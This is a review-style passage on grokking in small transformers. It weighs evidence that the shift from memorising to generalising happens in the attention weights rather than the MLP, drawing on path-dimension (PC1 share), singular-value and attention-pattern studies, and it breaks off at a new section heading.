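# Attention and MLP weights as sites of structural change when transformers grok

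## Grokking and the weight matrices of a transformer

A transformer groks when it starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that when a small transformer groks, its attention weights move along fewer directions than the weights of its feed-forward (MLP) layers. Researchers disagree about what this shows. The change from memorising to generalising may happen in the attention weights, but other work places the generalising computation in the embeddings and the MLP.

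Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models. Their weights are adjustable numbers, and training changes all of them a little at a time to reduce errors on the training examples. Research on grokking uses transformers small enough to train quickly and to examine one matrix at a time (Xu's have about 150,000 to 1.5 million weights).

### One run of modular addition

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the phenomenon in small transformers that had to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. A typical task is addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 = 110 becomes 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60.

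Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on 2,822 of these pairs, or 30%, and kept the other 6,587 for testing. The input is three tokens, a, b and "=", and the network gives its answer at the "=" position. All 29 runs that eventually grokked had fitted their training pairs by step 250. Test accuracy first reached 95%, Mehendale and Chopra's threshold for the onset of grokking, between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending only on the random seed. The rise was gradual, though short compared with the wait before it. On average, test accuracy was 16% three thousand steps before the onset and 82% five hundred steps before it.

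Other studies report different onsets. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, sets the threshold at 90% and finds that addition reaches it at about step 2,900 when half the table is used for training. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, require 99%, train a wider transformer on 20% of the table, and report onsets between 32,000 and 80,000 steps. The different thresholds probably explain little of that gap, since the last part of the rise is quick. The amount of training data is a more likely cause. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, composing permutations, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to onset by 40–50% when the training share was around 25–30%.

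### Why the experiments use weight decay

Most of these runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, in addition to the update that reduces the training error. A weight that receives no other update shrinks to about 2% of its starting size in 4,000 steps.

Many settings of the weights fit the same training pairs, some by acting as a lookup table and others by computing the rule. According to earlier theory summarised by Manir and Rupa, computing the rule takes smaller weights overall, so weight decay gradually pulls the network towards it once the training error is close to zero. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that the generalising mechanism grew gradually, and that test accuracy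 jumped only afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

The strength of weight decay has a large effect on how long a network takes to generalise. In the experiments on addition modulo 97 in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), some runs without decay needed more than 500,000 steps to generalise, even with 40% of the addition table to train on, while every run with decay generalised within 6,000. *Omnigrok* (2022) likewise reports that weaker decay lengthens the period of overfitting. At the strongest setting in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics*, the networks generalised without any pronounced delay, so there was hardly any grokking to study. In some of Manir and Rupa's networks, strong decay prevented the network from fitting even the training pairs.

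Weight decay isn't strictly necessary for grokking. The best-known curve in Power and colleagues, for division modulo 97, comes from a run without it. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. Nanda and colleagues report no grokking without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. But their main experiment lasted 40,000 steps, and a run of that length would also have ended before the transition in Power's network, which showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000.

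The same caution applies to memorising runs, which fit their training data but don't generalise, and which researchers use as controls. Mehendale and Chopra have seven, none of which generalised within 25,000 steps. One failed to grok despite having the normal weight decay of 1.0, and the other six had weight decay set to 0.1 or 0.3.

### From embedding to answer

Mehendale and Chopra's network follows the design that Nanda and colleagues used. Its embedding matrix W_E holds a row of 128 numbers for each symbol, so the three tokens of an input with a = 60 and b = 50 become three such rows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, in which each position carries a running vector, here of 128 numbers, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back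 to them.

The vector at "=" contains nothing about 60 or 50 until attention brings that information over. W_Q converts the vector at "=" into a query, and W_K converts the vector at every position into a key. The dot products of the query with the keys determine each position's share of attention, and the shares add up to one. W_V extracts a value, the content to be moved, from each position. The layer averages the values according to the shares, uses W_O to convert the average back into 128 numbers, and adds the result to the vector at "=". Four attention heads do this in parallel, each with queries, keys and values of 32 numbers.

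Elhage and colleagues stress that where attention takes information from, which depends on W_Q and W_K, is separable from what information it moves, which depends on W_V and W_O. A claim about "the attention weights" may therefore hold for only one of these pairs.

After attention, the vector at "=" holds information about both numbers. The MLP works on this vector alone. W_in expands it to 512 hidden units, a simple nonlinear function (ReLU) sets the negative values to zero, and W_out brings the result back to 128 numbers. If attention only mixed the two inputs in fixed proportions and nothing nonlinear followed, no choice of weights could get every sum right, because sums wrap around after 96. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the vector into 98 scores, one for each number and one for the "=" symbol. The highest score is the answer, which is 13 in a network that has grokked.

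| Matrix | Shape | Weights | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 97 × 128 | 12,416 | turns a number's symbol into a vector |
| W_Q | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | makes queries |
| W_K | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | makes keys |
| W_V | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | extracts the content that attention moves |
| W_O | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | puts that content into the residual stream |
| W_in | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | feeds the hidden units of the MLP |
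| W_out | 512 × 128 | 65,536 | puts the MLP's result into the residual stream |
| W_U | 128 × 98 | 12,544 | turns the final vector into scores |

The shapes for W_Q, W_K and W_V combine the four heads, each with a 128 × 32 block. W_in has as many weights as the four attention projections together. Xu's networks of the same width have 256 hidden units instead of 512, which halves the size of the two MLP matrices, which Xu calls W_up and W_down.

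The network's architecture does not determine which of these matrices perform the addition. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns the inputs into sines and cosines, which attention and the MLP combine using trigonometric identities. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a related arithmetic task and traces the addition to W_V, W_O and the MLP in the network's second layer, after W_Q and W_K determine where the information comes from.

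### Singular values and effective rank

A matrix turns one vector into another, and it stretches some directions more than others. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two directions are at right angles, and their stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of the matrix. Every matrix can be described this way, but the output directions generally differ from the input directions, so the matrix rotates as well as stretches.

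The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 2 in the example. If the smaller singular value were 0, the rank would be 1, and the matrix would map every input onto a single line. Rank is nearly useless for trained networks, because random initial values and noisy updates leave almost every singular value slightly above zero. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.03 has rank 2, although for most purposes it behaves like a matrix of rank 1.

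Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version of rank that need not be a whole number. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. Singular values of 3 and 1 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which give an effective rank of about 1.75. For 3 and 0.03, it is about 1.06. A random matrix has an effective rank close to the maximum. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network without attention, whose first-layer matrix has 128 singular values and starts with an effective rank of 114.6.

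### The rank of a matrix and the dimension of its path

Effective rank describes a matrix at one moment, while Xu's disputed comparison concerns how the matrix changes over the whole of training. The vocabulary makes these two properties easy to confuse.

To measure the path, Xu saves copies of each matrix during training (on one task, every 200 steps, or about 101 copies per run) and subtracts the starting matrix from each. Each difference is a point in a space with one dimension per matrix entry (16,384 for a 128 × 128 matrix). Principal component analysis finds the line through this space along which the points are most spread out. The PC1 share is the percentage of the total variance that lies along that line. In Xu's runs, it is 70–85% for the attention projections and 40–60% for the MLP weights.

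The calculation also uses singular values, but they come from the stack of saved copies rather than the weight matrix. A "direction" here is a pattern of change across all 16,384 weights, and that pattern can have any rank from 1 to 128. Xu calls a path with a PC1 share above 70% "effectively rank-1", which a reader could easily mistake for a description of the matrix.

Neither a high PC1 share nor a low effective rank implies the other, as two small examples show. If weight decay alone acts on the 2 × 2 matrix above, multiplying it by 0.999 at every step, all its entries shrink in proportion. The matrix therefore moves in a straight line towards zero, and its PC1 share is 100%. Its singular values also shrink in proportion, so its effective rank stays at 1.75. In the second example, a matrix maps every input onto a line, and that line turns steadily through a full circle during training.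 The matrix always has rank 1, but its path is a circle, which spreads equally along two directions, so its PC1 share is only 50%.

So a simple path, indicated by a high PC1 share, doesn't imply that a matrix has low rank, or vice versa. Xu measures both, and tracks the singular values of W_Q and W_K across checkpoints in a separate analysis.

### SCAN and Dyck-1

Xu compared attention with MLP weights on two tasks other than modular addition. One was SCAN, in which the network translates commands into action sequences, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Xu trained an encoder–decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers processes the command and another produces the actions, on 2,048 of roughly 14,000 examples. A run counted as grokked when the model got at least 98% of the unseen sequences right in three consecutive evaluations.

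In Dyck-1, the network takes a string of 24 brackets and outputs, at each position, the number of brackets still open. For "(()", the correct outputs are 1, 2, 1. The training set has 50 strings and the test set has 5,000. The network has two layers of width 128.

Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic saved only the four attention projections. The comparison therefore leaves out modular addition, for which Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the generalising circuit.

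## The case that grokking happens mainly in the attention weights

The case for attention comes from a series of preprints by Yongzhong Xu, released between February and April 2026. The main evidence is that the attention projections move along fewer directions than the MLP weights while a network groks. Xu also found that the pattern of singular values in W_Q and W_K changes around the time the network generalises. In later preprints, Xu reports that the main directions of movement in the attention weights are related to the rule the network is learning.

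### Transformers without an MLP

In the first paper of the series, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained transformers that had attention but no MLP on sequences of 32 tokens in which markers flagged up to six values. The network had to add the flagged values modulo 8 or 16 and ignore everything else. Each attention projection had 16,384 weights, yet three or four directions accounted for 90% of the variance in its path through training. W_V and W_O needed fewer directions than W_Q and W_K.

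When Xu added MLP layers, the path spread over more directions, and the networks generalised less well for the same amount of training. The preprint gives no figures for this comparison, and it concerns learning in general rather than grokking. Still, this result was the first hint in the series that simple paths are typical of attention in particular, and it probably explains why Xu's next study saved only the attention matrices.

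### Computing the PC1 share

For grokking, Xu switched to a simpler summary, the PC1 share, and computed it separately for each matrix. Once the starting matrix has been subtracted from every saved copy, three steps remain:

1. Flatten each difference into one long row of numbers, and stack the rows.
2. Centre the stack by subtracting from each column its own average.
3. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the stack, which yields its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

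PC1 share = 100 × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Suppose a "matrix" has only two weights, and three saved copies differ from the starting weights by (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 0). The first weight moves steadily, while the second rises and then returns to its starting value. The column averages are 2 and 1/6, and subtracting them gives (−1, −1/6), (0, 1/3) and (1, −1/6). The squares add up to 2 in the first column and 1/6 in the second. These sums are the squared singular values because the two centred columns are at right angles. The PC1 share is therefore 2 / (2 + 1/6), or about 92%.

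Without centring, the same three points give 99%, because the average distance from the start then counts as variance along the first direction. Xu centres the data in the studies of modular arithmetic, SCAN and Dyck-1, but not in a later study of several tasks at once, so the later study's percentages aren't strictly comparable with the others.

### One direction in modular arithmetic

Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 parameters on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. It grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², reaching 90% test accuracy at an average step between 1,900 and 3,400, depending on the operation. On the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, it never got beyond 78%. Xu ran each operation with three random seeds, both with a weight decay of 1.0 and with none, and saved the four attention projections of each layer every 100 steps. Training stopped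 soon after a network had grokked, so a typical run on addition produced only about 30 copies of these weights.

In the runs that grokked, the PC1 share was 68–83%. As a baseline, Xu generated random walks with steps of the same lengths as the real ones but in random directions. The real shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of the random walks. They also stayed well above the baseline in a much slower setting, with three layers, a tenth of the weight decay and a twentieth of the learning rate, where addition took about 570,000 steps to grok. The runs without weight decay also had "moderately high" shares, so in modular arithmetic a high share alone doesn't identify a run that groks.

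The share falls when one network has to learn several rules. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained networks on addition and multiplication together and found shares of 55–77%. With a² + b² as a third task, the shares were 49–65%. Leaving out the centring would normally raise these figures, so the change of method is unlikely to explain the drop. Xu attributes it to a network needing more directions to accommodate more rules, which fits the idea that the directions are related to what the network learns. But with three tasks, the memorising runs without weight decay had higher shares (70–80%) than the runs that grokked.

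The shares also differed within attention, at 69–77% for W_V and 55–59% for W_Q and W_K in the two-task networks. The order was similar in the attention-only networks. If a narrow path marks where the important change happens, these results point more to W_V, which determines what information attention moves, than to W_Q and W_K, which determine which positions it attends to.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) further supports the idea that a few directions are enough. In networks trained on three tasks, the first direction explained 90–97% of the variance. Two to four directions were enough to rebuild even the largest network, with 2.2 million parameters, to 95% of its accuracy. Removing any one of the first three directions ruined performance on all three tasks. The leading directions are therefore unlikely to be a mere by-product of training, although the result doesn't show which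 matrices they run through.

### Attention against the MLP

The direct comparison comes from the study of SCAN, where the model translates commands into actions, and Dyck-1, where it counts open brackets. These tasks differ from modular arithmetic in almost every respect, including the kind of transformer used. If the same pattern appears in all three, it probably doesn't depend on one architecture or on modular arithmetic.

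| | Modular arithmetic | Dyck-1 | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 2 | 3 encoder, 3 decoder |
| Width | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Interval between copies | 100 steps | 200 steps | 200–500 steps |
| PC1 share, attention | 68–83% | 70–85% | 70–85% |
| PC1 share, MLP | not saved | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| PC1 share without weight decay | "moderately high" | 15–30% | 15–30% |

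Xu found the gap between attention and MLP weights on both new tasks. The runs that grokked exceeded the random walks by more than three standard deviations in every weight matrix of the deepest layer. Unlike in modular arithmetic, the memorising runs differed clearly from the grokking runs, with shares of only 15–30%. Xu concludes that the transition is "primarily mediated by the attention mechanism".

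Xu doesn't explain why a narrow path would mark the site of the transition, but there is a plausible reason. When a matrix moves along one line, thousands of its weights change in fixed proportion to one another, as they would in a single coordinated reorganisation. Movement spread over many directions is more likely to reflect many separate adjustments. Grokking looks like one coordinated change, so the matrices with the narrowest paths are a natural place to look for it. But weight decay can also produce a narrow path by shrinking a matrix, so the argument needs support from other evidence.

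The conclusion has little prominence in the preprint. It appears in a figure caption, while the abstract and closing section are mostly about the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two successive training updates depends on their order. The defect rose before generalisation on all three kinds of task. The Dyck-1 comparison is better documented than the SCAN one, because the description of the SCAN experiment lists only attention matrices among the saved weights, although a figure also shows MLP shares for SCAN.

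The PC1 share also doesn't follow the same course on every task. Xu recomputed it at each step from all the copies saved up to that point. In one Dyck-1 run, it began to fall at step 600, well before the network reached a stable 98% test accuracy at step 2,900, and by the end of grokking it had dropped from about 87% to about 52%. On SCAN, it kept rising during and after the transition. Xu suggests that the SCAN encoder may settle first, hiding a later spreading-out in the decoder. The preprints disagree about modular arithmetic. The original study reports that the share rises as grokking progresses, but the study of SCAN and Dyck-1 lists modular arithmetic among the tasks on which it falls before grokking. Xu accepts that a change in the PC1 share does not reliably signal approaching generalisation.

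### The singular values of W_Q and W_K

Xu's second line of evidence concerns the matrices rather than their paths. A query matrix whose largest singular value is far above the others responds mainly to one direction in its input. When the two largest values are almost equal, no single direction dominates, and a tiny change in the weights can rotate the strongest direction by a large angle. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) doubles every vector. Adding 0.01 to its top-left entry makes (1, 0) the strongest direction, while adding 0.01 to both zeros instead makes it (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away.

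In the study of modular arithmetic, the spectral gap (the difference between the two largest singular values) shrank to between 0.002 and 0.02 in all 12 runs that grokked, then grew 15- to 25-fold.

Xu also followed the commutator of W_Q and W_K, which is unrelated to the commutator defect apart from the name. It is the overall size of W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q, and it is zero when the order of multiplication makes no difference, for instance when two symmetric matrices stretch along the same directions. One run on addition went through these stages:

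| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | the second and third singular values draw closer together |
| 1,700 | the two largest singular values become almost equal |
| 2,000 | the commutator defect rises sharply |
| 2,700 | the commutator of W_Q and W_K peaks |
| 2,800 | one singular value pulls ahead |
| 3,100 | test accuracy reaches 90% |

In Xu's interpretation, the near-tie between singular values makes the leading directions of attention unstable, so updates from different batches push them different ways. Once one singular value is clearly the largest, W_Q and W_K take on a shared orientation, their commutator collapses, and the network generalises. Memorising runs did not show this sequence. This argument is stronger than the PC1 share alone because it rests on a specific change in the attention matrices shortly before generalisation.

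### A later gap on SCAN and Dyck-1

The same analysis also separated the runs that grokked from those that didn't on SCAN and Dyck-1. In the Dyck-1 network, the three largest singular values of W_Q began close together, at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000, the largest value in one run was 1.24 and the second largest was below 0.001, so W_Q was practically rank 1. Without weight decay, the gap between the two largest values never exceeded 0.14. On SCAN, the gap grew from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62 in the runs that grokked and stayed below 0.04 in the others.

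The commutator showed the same pattern. It started at about 8 on Dyck-1 and 11 on SCAN, which is what random matrices of these sizes produce. In the runs that grokked on Dyck-1, it fell below 0.1, and all four heads changed together. It also fell on SCAN, but in the runs without weight decay it stayed near its starting values on both tasks.

The timing was different, however. On both tasks the gap was still small when test accuracy reached 95%, and it kept growing for thousands of steps. Xu therefore revised the earlier account, concluding that on SCAN and Dyck-1 one singular value comes to dominate as a consequence of grokking, when weight decay compresses a network that already generalises.

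Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as a gap and what counts as grokking. In modular arithmetic, the gap grew 15- to 25-fold from a minimum of 0.002–0.02, reaching somewhere between 0.03 and 0.5. In the Dyck-1 runs, whose matrices are the same size, the gap was 0.03 before training and 1.89 by the end. The early study may thus describe the gap first opening, and the later one its full development. Training on modular arithmetic also ended too soon after grokking to show any later growth. The Dyck-1 runs reached the 95% threshold between steps 600 and 1,400, but a stable 98% only between steps 2,900 and 7,500, so part of the growth that Xu places after grokking could come before it by the stricter standard.

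The commutator is weak evidence for a reorganisation that precedes generalisation on these tasks. It declined from the start, and Xu treats a temporary stall in that decline as its peak. The stall came at step 600 in all three Dyck-1 runs and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, even though the onset of grokking differed by hundreds of steps or more between seeds. The commutator's final collapse also doesn't require W_Q and W_K to align. If two 128 × 128 matrices each keep a single direction with a singular value of 1.24, and the directions are unrelated, the commutator is typically only about 0.2. Most of the fall from 8 could therefore come from the loss of rank alone. Attention also takes dot products of queries and keys rather than multiplying W_Q by W_K as the commutator does, and those dot products can stay exactly the same while the commutator changes.

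In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) took the leading direction of five successive changes in the attention weights and measured how much of the movement along it came from weight decay and how much from the gradient, the part of each update that reduces the training error. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement on Dyck-1 and 89% on SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5% on Dyck-1 and 0.2% on SCAN, and weight decay supplied most of the movement. This supports the view that later compression, not continued learning, keeps the leading direction so prominent, but the evidence is clear only on SCAN. Late in training on Dyck-1, the gradient again supplied 87% of the movement.

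The same preprint reports that all four heads in the first layer of the grokked Dyck-1 network spread their attention almost evenly over the brackets seen so far. Even attention is a sensible way to count brackets. If an opening bracket is worth +1 and a closing one −1, the average over "(()" is 1/3, and multiplying by the three positions gives the correct depth of 1. The memorising networks instead attended sharply to particular positions. This is good evidence that attention contributes to the general rule on this task.

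It also suggests why W_Q loses so much of its rank. A head attends evenly when its queries and keys contain no information, so the Dyck-1 network hardly needs W_Q and W_K in that layer, and weight decay can shrink them. When Xu turned weight decay off after grokking, attention became less even, but test accuracy stayed at 97%, compared with 98% with decay left on. The network evidently does not rely on the extreme compression to generalise.

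The two lines of evidence come from different tasks. In modular arithmetic, the singular values change before generalisation, but Xu saved no MLP weights for comparison. The comparison with the MLP is available for SCAN and Dyck-1, but in those tasks the dominant singular value emerges after generalisation.

### What the leading directions do

The narrow path would matter little if movement along it were unrelated to the task. Xu (2026) examined this relationship for modular arithmetic in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*. Xu derived directions of movement from 20 successive updates to the attention weights and called the leading ones the "spectral edge". These differ from the PC1 direction, which summarises all the movement since the start of training.

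No single attention head dominated the movement. The largest contribution from one head was about 14%, and an even split over the eight heads would give 12.5%. Xu therefore tested how the directions affect the network's computation, by shifting the attention weights slightly along one direction and recording how much the network's final internal vector changes for every pair of inputs. For addition, averaging these changes over all pairs with the same sum gives 97 numbers, one for each sum. If the network's sensitivity rises and falls in a regular wave across the sums, a single frequency will account for much of the variation.

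For addition, the three leading directions all peaked at 25 or 26 cycles. In the clearest case, the peak frequency accounted for 40% of the variation, compared with 2% if all frequencies contributed equally. Nanda and colleagues had found that a finished network adds using sines and cosines, so the movement of the attention weights during training seems to affect the network through the same kind of functions that its final circuit uses.

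Multiplication showed no such pattern until Xu arranged the numbers differently. Modulo 97, every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5. For example, 5 × 25 = 125, which is 28 modulo 97, so 5, 25 and 28 are 5¹, 5² and 5³. Multiplying two numbers therefore means adding their exponents. With the inputs arranged by exponent, all three leading directions peaked at 29 cycles, and the share of that frequency in the first direction rose from 5% to 32%. For addition, arranging the inputs by exponent weakened the pattern, so the improvement for multiplication doesn't come from simply trying another arrangement.

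The results for the other two operations were weaker. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated on single frequencies than the lesser ones, which Xu reports as a negative result. For a² + b², none of five ways of arranging the inputs produced one dominant frequency. Combining the patterns of addition and multiplication makes some sense, because a² + b² equals (a + b)² − 2ab, but it explained only 16% of the effect.

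On Dyck-1, Xu also deleted the first two leading directions from the attention weights of grokked networks, which lowered accuracy by 0.58 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting two random directions had no measurable effect. On SCAN, accuracy fell by 0.49 for a grokked network and 0.03 for a memorising one. These results, together with the finding that networks fail to grok modular arithmetic when training can move the weights only along their leading directions, suggest that particular directions in the attention weights matter a great deal to a network that generalises.

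The random directions are a weak control, though. Weight decay shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, so a direction in which it causes most of the movement is likely to overlap with the weights. Deleting that direction may remove a large part of attention, while deleting two random directions out of the 131,072 in the Dyck-1 network removes almost nothing. A fairer control would delete a component of the same size.

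Xu is the sole author of every preprint in the series, and all of them use small networks on artificial tasks. In the comparison of attention with the MLP, Xu gives the model sizes as about 150,000 parameters for Dyck-1 and 1.5 million for SCAN. Both figures are probably too low, since the attention and MLP matrices together have about 262,000 weights on Dyck-1, and the attention matrices alone have 2.36 million on SCAN. Xu does not claim that the frequency patterns extend beyond modular arithmetic. Both follow-up preprints took their directions only from the attention weights, so they cannot show whether movement in the MLP is as closely connected to the rule.

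## The case that generalisation waits for the attention pattern

Another argument for attention is based on which tokens the network attends to, rather than how its weights move. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) argue that a transformer cannot generalise until it attends enough to every token the answer depends on, and that memorising the training data delays this. If they are right, then even if the MLP did all the arithmetic, the network could not generalise until attention supplied the right inputs.

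### Every relevant token needs some attention

The theory covers a network that has one layer and one attention head and gives its answer at a fixed position such as "=". Attention pools the tokens' value vectors into one vector, and the MLP turns that vector into scores. The positions that determine the answer are called informative.

Take two inputs that differ in one number, such as 60 + 50 and 61 + 50, and so have different answers. If the first number gets only 1% of the attention, the two pooled vectors are almost identical. The MLP can tell them apart only if it is steep, meaning that a tiny change in its input causes a large change in its output. Hidajat and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

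α(s) + α(s′) ≥ c / (L × Δ)

Here α(s) and α(s′) are the shares of attention on the token that differs between inputs s and s′, and c is the difference in scores needed to separate the answers. L is the MLP's Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness), and Δ is the largest distance between that token's value vector and the weighted average of the others. With c = 1, L = 10 and Δ = 2, the two shares must add up to at least 0.05.

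The theorem claims slightly more than its proof establishes. It requires every informative token to reach the threshold in every input, while the proof covers only the sum of the token's shares in a pair of inputs. This hardly matters for modular addition, because changing one number always changes the answer. For a given b, at most one value of a can therefore have a share below half the threshold.

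The theorem also states the converse, that a network with the right attention and an MLP of the right size will generalise, but Hidajat and colleagues assume this rather than prove it. They rely on earlier work, including *Omnigrok*, for the claim that a generalising network has an MLP with limited weights.

Nobody knows the value of the threshold, which is a bigger problem for a claim about timing. Uniform attention over five tokens gives each token a weight of 0.2. If the threshold is lower than that, an untrained network that attends roughly evenly already meets the condition, and the delay in generalisation must have another cause. Experiments that fix attention at uniform test this possibility directly. Larger value vectors also lower the threshold, so W_V can compensate for weak attention.

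### Why memorisation might hold attention back

Hidajat and colleagues begin their explanation of the delay with the gradient. Suppose that early in training, the network gives the correct answer to 60 + 50 a probability of 0.5. The loss on this example is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If more attention to the "50" would raise the probability, the gradient pushes the network to attend to it more.

Now suppose the MLP memorises this pair and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999. The loss is 0.001, so perfect attention could reduce it by at most 0.001. The error signal at the output, which is roughly one minus the probability of the correct answer, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001. This signal passes back through the MLP to reach attention, so attention's gradient also becomes about 500 times smaller if the MLP is no more sensitive to its input than before. The pairs that the network still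 gets wrong are in the test set, which doesn't affect training.

Hidajat and colleagues prove that the gradient for each attention score (the dot product of a query and a key) is at most 2 × L × ‖W_V‖ × √(2 × loss), where ‖W_V‖ is the largest singular value of W_V. They divide training into four phases:

1. The MLP memorises the training pairs, using whatever mixture of tokens attention happens to supply.
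2. With the loss near zero, attention gets almost no gradient, while weight decay slowly shrinks the MLP. Hidajat and colleagues call this the "explaining-away plateau".
3. The MLP becomes too small to hold all the memorised answers. The training loss rises slightly, and attention moves towards the informative tokens.
4. Every informative token has enough attention, and test accuracy jumps.

If weight decay ends the plateau, weaker decay should lengthen it. Hidajat and colleagues put the plateau's minimum length at (2/λ) × ln(starting size / target size), where λ is the fraction of the weights that decay removes at each step. For λ = 0.001 and an MLP that has to shrink by half, this gives a minimum of 1,386 steps, but weights multiplied by 0.999 at every step halve in 693. The derivation starts from an upper limit on the size of the weights, so it gives a time by which they will have shrunk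 enough, not a minimum. An inverse relationship between the plateau's length and weight decay is still plausible.

Another reason to doubt the mechanism is that once a model fits its training data, the gradient shrinks for other weights as well as for attention. *Clustering Head* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2024) proves a similar limit on the gradient of all the weights of a small transformer together. Attention is at a particular disadvantage only if the MLP learns first.

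A small gradient also need not produce small updates. Hidajat and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out in another context that multiplying every gradient by a constant therefore leaves AdamW's updates almost unchanged. If attention's gradient became 500 times smaller and stayed there, its weights could soon be moving about as fast as before. Attention would then stop learning only if the remaining gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, which the bound does not show.

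The order of events is uncertain too. In Hidajat and colleagues' account, the memorised solution has to weaken before attention can learn the right pattern, but in the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the memorised solution weakened only after the generalising mechanism had grown.

### What there is to ignore in modular addition

The argument only works if some tokens are worth ignoring. Hidajat and colleagues' input has five tokens: a start marker, a, "+", b and "=". The start marker, "+" and "=" are irrelevant but the same in every input, so attending to them weakens the signal from a and b without adding anything misleading. Moving from even to ideal attention raises each number's share of attention from 0.2 to 0.5, and making W_V 2.5 times as large would have much the same effect.

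Networks also grok with the three-token input that Mehendale and Chopra used, where only "=" is irrelevant and uniform attention already gives each number a third of the weight. It is hard to see why finding the right tokens would take thousands of steps in that case.

Hidajat and colleagues also tested sparse parity, where the answer depends on 3 of 20 bits and the other 17 vary, so attention has to filter out much more irrelevant input than in modular addition. Yet modular addition had the clearest delay, while the transitions on sparse parity and permutation composition were noisier or faster. The tasks differ in other ways, but if the search for relevant tokens caused most of the delay, sparse parity should have shown a clearer delay than modular addition.

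### Forcing and guiding attention

The main experiments used addition modulo 113, with 30% of the table for training and five random seeds. The network had a width of 64 and trained for 10,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0. Attention's gradient rose sharply during memorisation, then fell by orders of magnitude. The attention pattern came close to the ideal of half on each number before test accuracy rose.

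Hidajat and colleagues then controlled attention directly. When they forced it onto the irrelevant tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance, even if they also controlled the size of the MLP's weights. This result is almost inevitable, because a network that attends only to those tokens receives the same vector for every sum and can't fit the training pairs either. With ideal attention, the network generalised partially when the size of the MLP's weights was left uncontrolled, and fully when it was controlled. In a separate test, a network with its attention frozen at the ideal pattern generalised far earlier than one that had to learn where to attend.

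They also tried guiding attention during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + β × D_KL(α* ‖ α)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual attention α is from the ideal α*. It is zero for ideal attention and ln 2.5, or about 0.92, for even attention over the five tokens. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each attention score is β times the actual share minus the ideal share. With even attention, that difference is −0.3 for each number and +0.2 for each irrelevant token. It doesn't depend on the ordinary loss, so the gradient doesn't vanish when memorisation makes that loss low.

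Hidajat and colleagues tried ten values of β from 0 to 5 and defined the onset of grokking as 99% test accuracy. Stronger penalties brought it forward. The delay grew roughly linearly with 1/β, as the theory predicts, except that very strong penalties reached a floor set by the earliest part of training. Several variations help to explain the effect:

- A short penalty early in training worked almost as well as a permanent one.
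- A target pattern copied from a trained network was nearly as effective as the ideal one.
- Rewarding concentrated attention in general also helped, but less than specifying where it should go.
- With β = 1, a network with new random weights generalised at least as fast as one that reused a pruned subnetwork from an earlier run.

These results are the best evidence for this view, but the ideal pattern gives the network more information than the positions of the numbers. Equal attention to a and b makes the pooled vector for 60 + 50 identical to the one for 50 + 60, so a network that memorises the answer to one can also answer the other. With 30% of the table in the training set, a network that only memorised would get about 30% of the test pairs right because it had seen them in the opposite order. If order is ignored, the training data would cover about 51% of the pairs.

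More training data can greatly shorten the delay, so part of the speed-up may come from this symmetry. A penalty that favoured attention shares of 0.6 and 0.4 would help separate the two effects, because it would still direct attention to the numbers but would not treat them identically.

### Slow attention without memorisation

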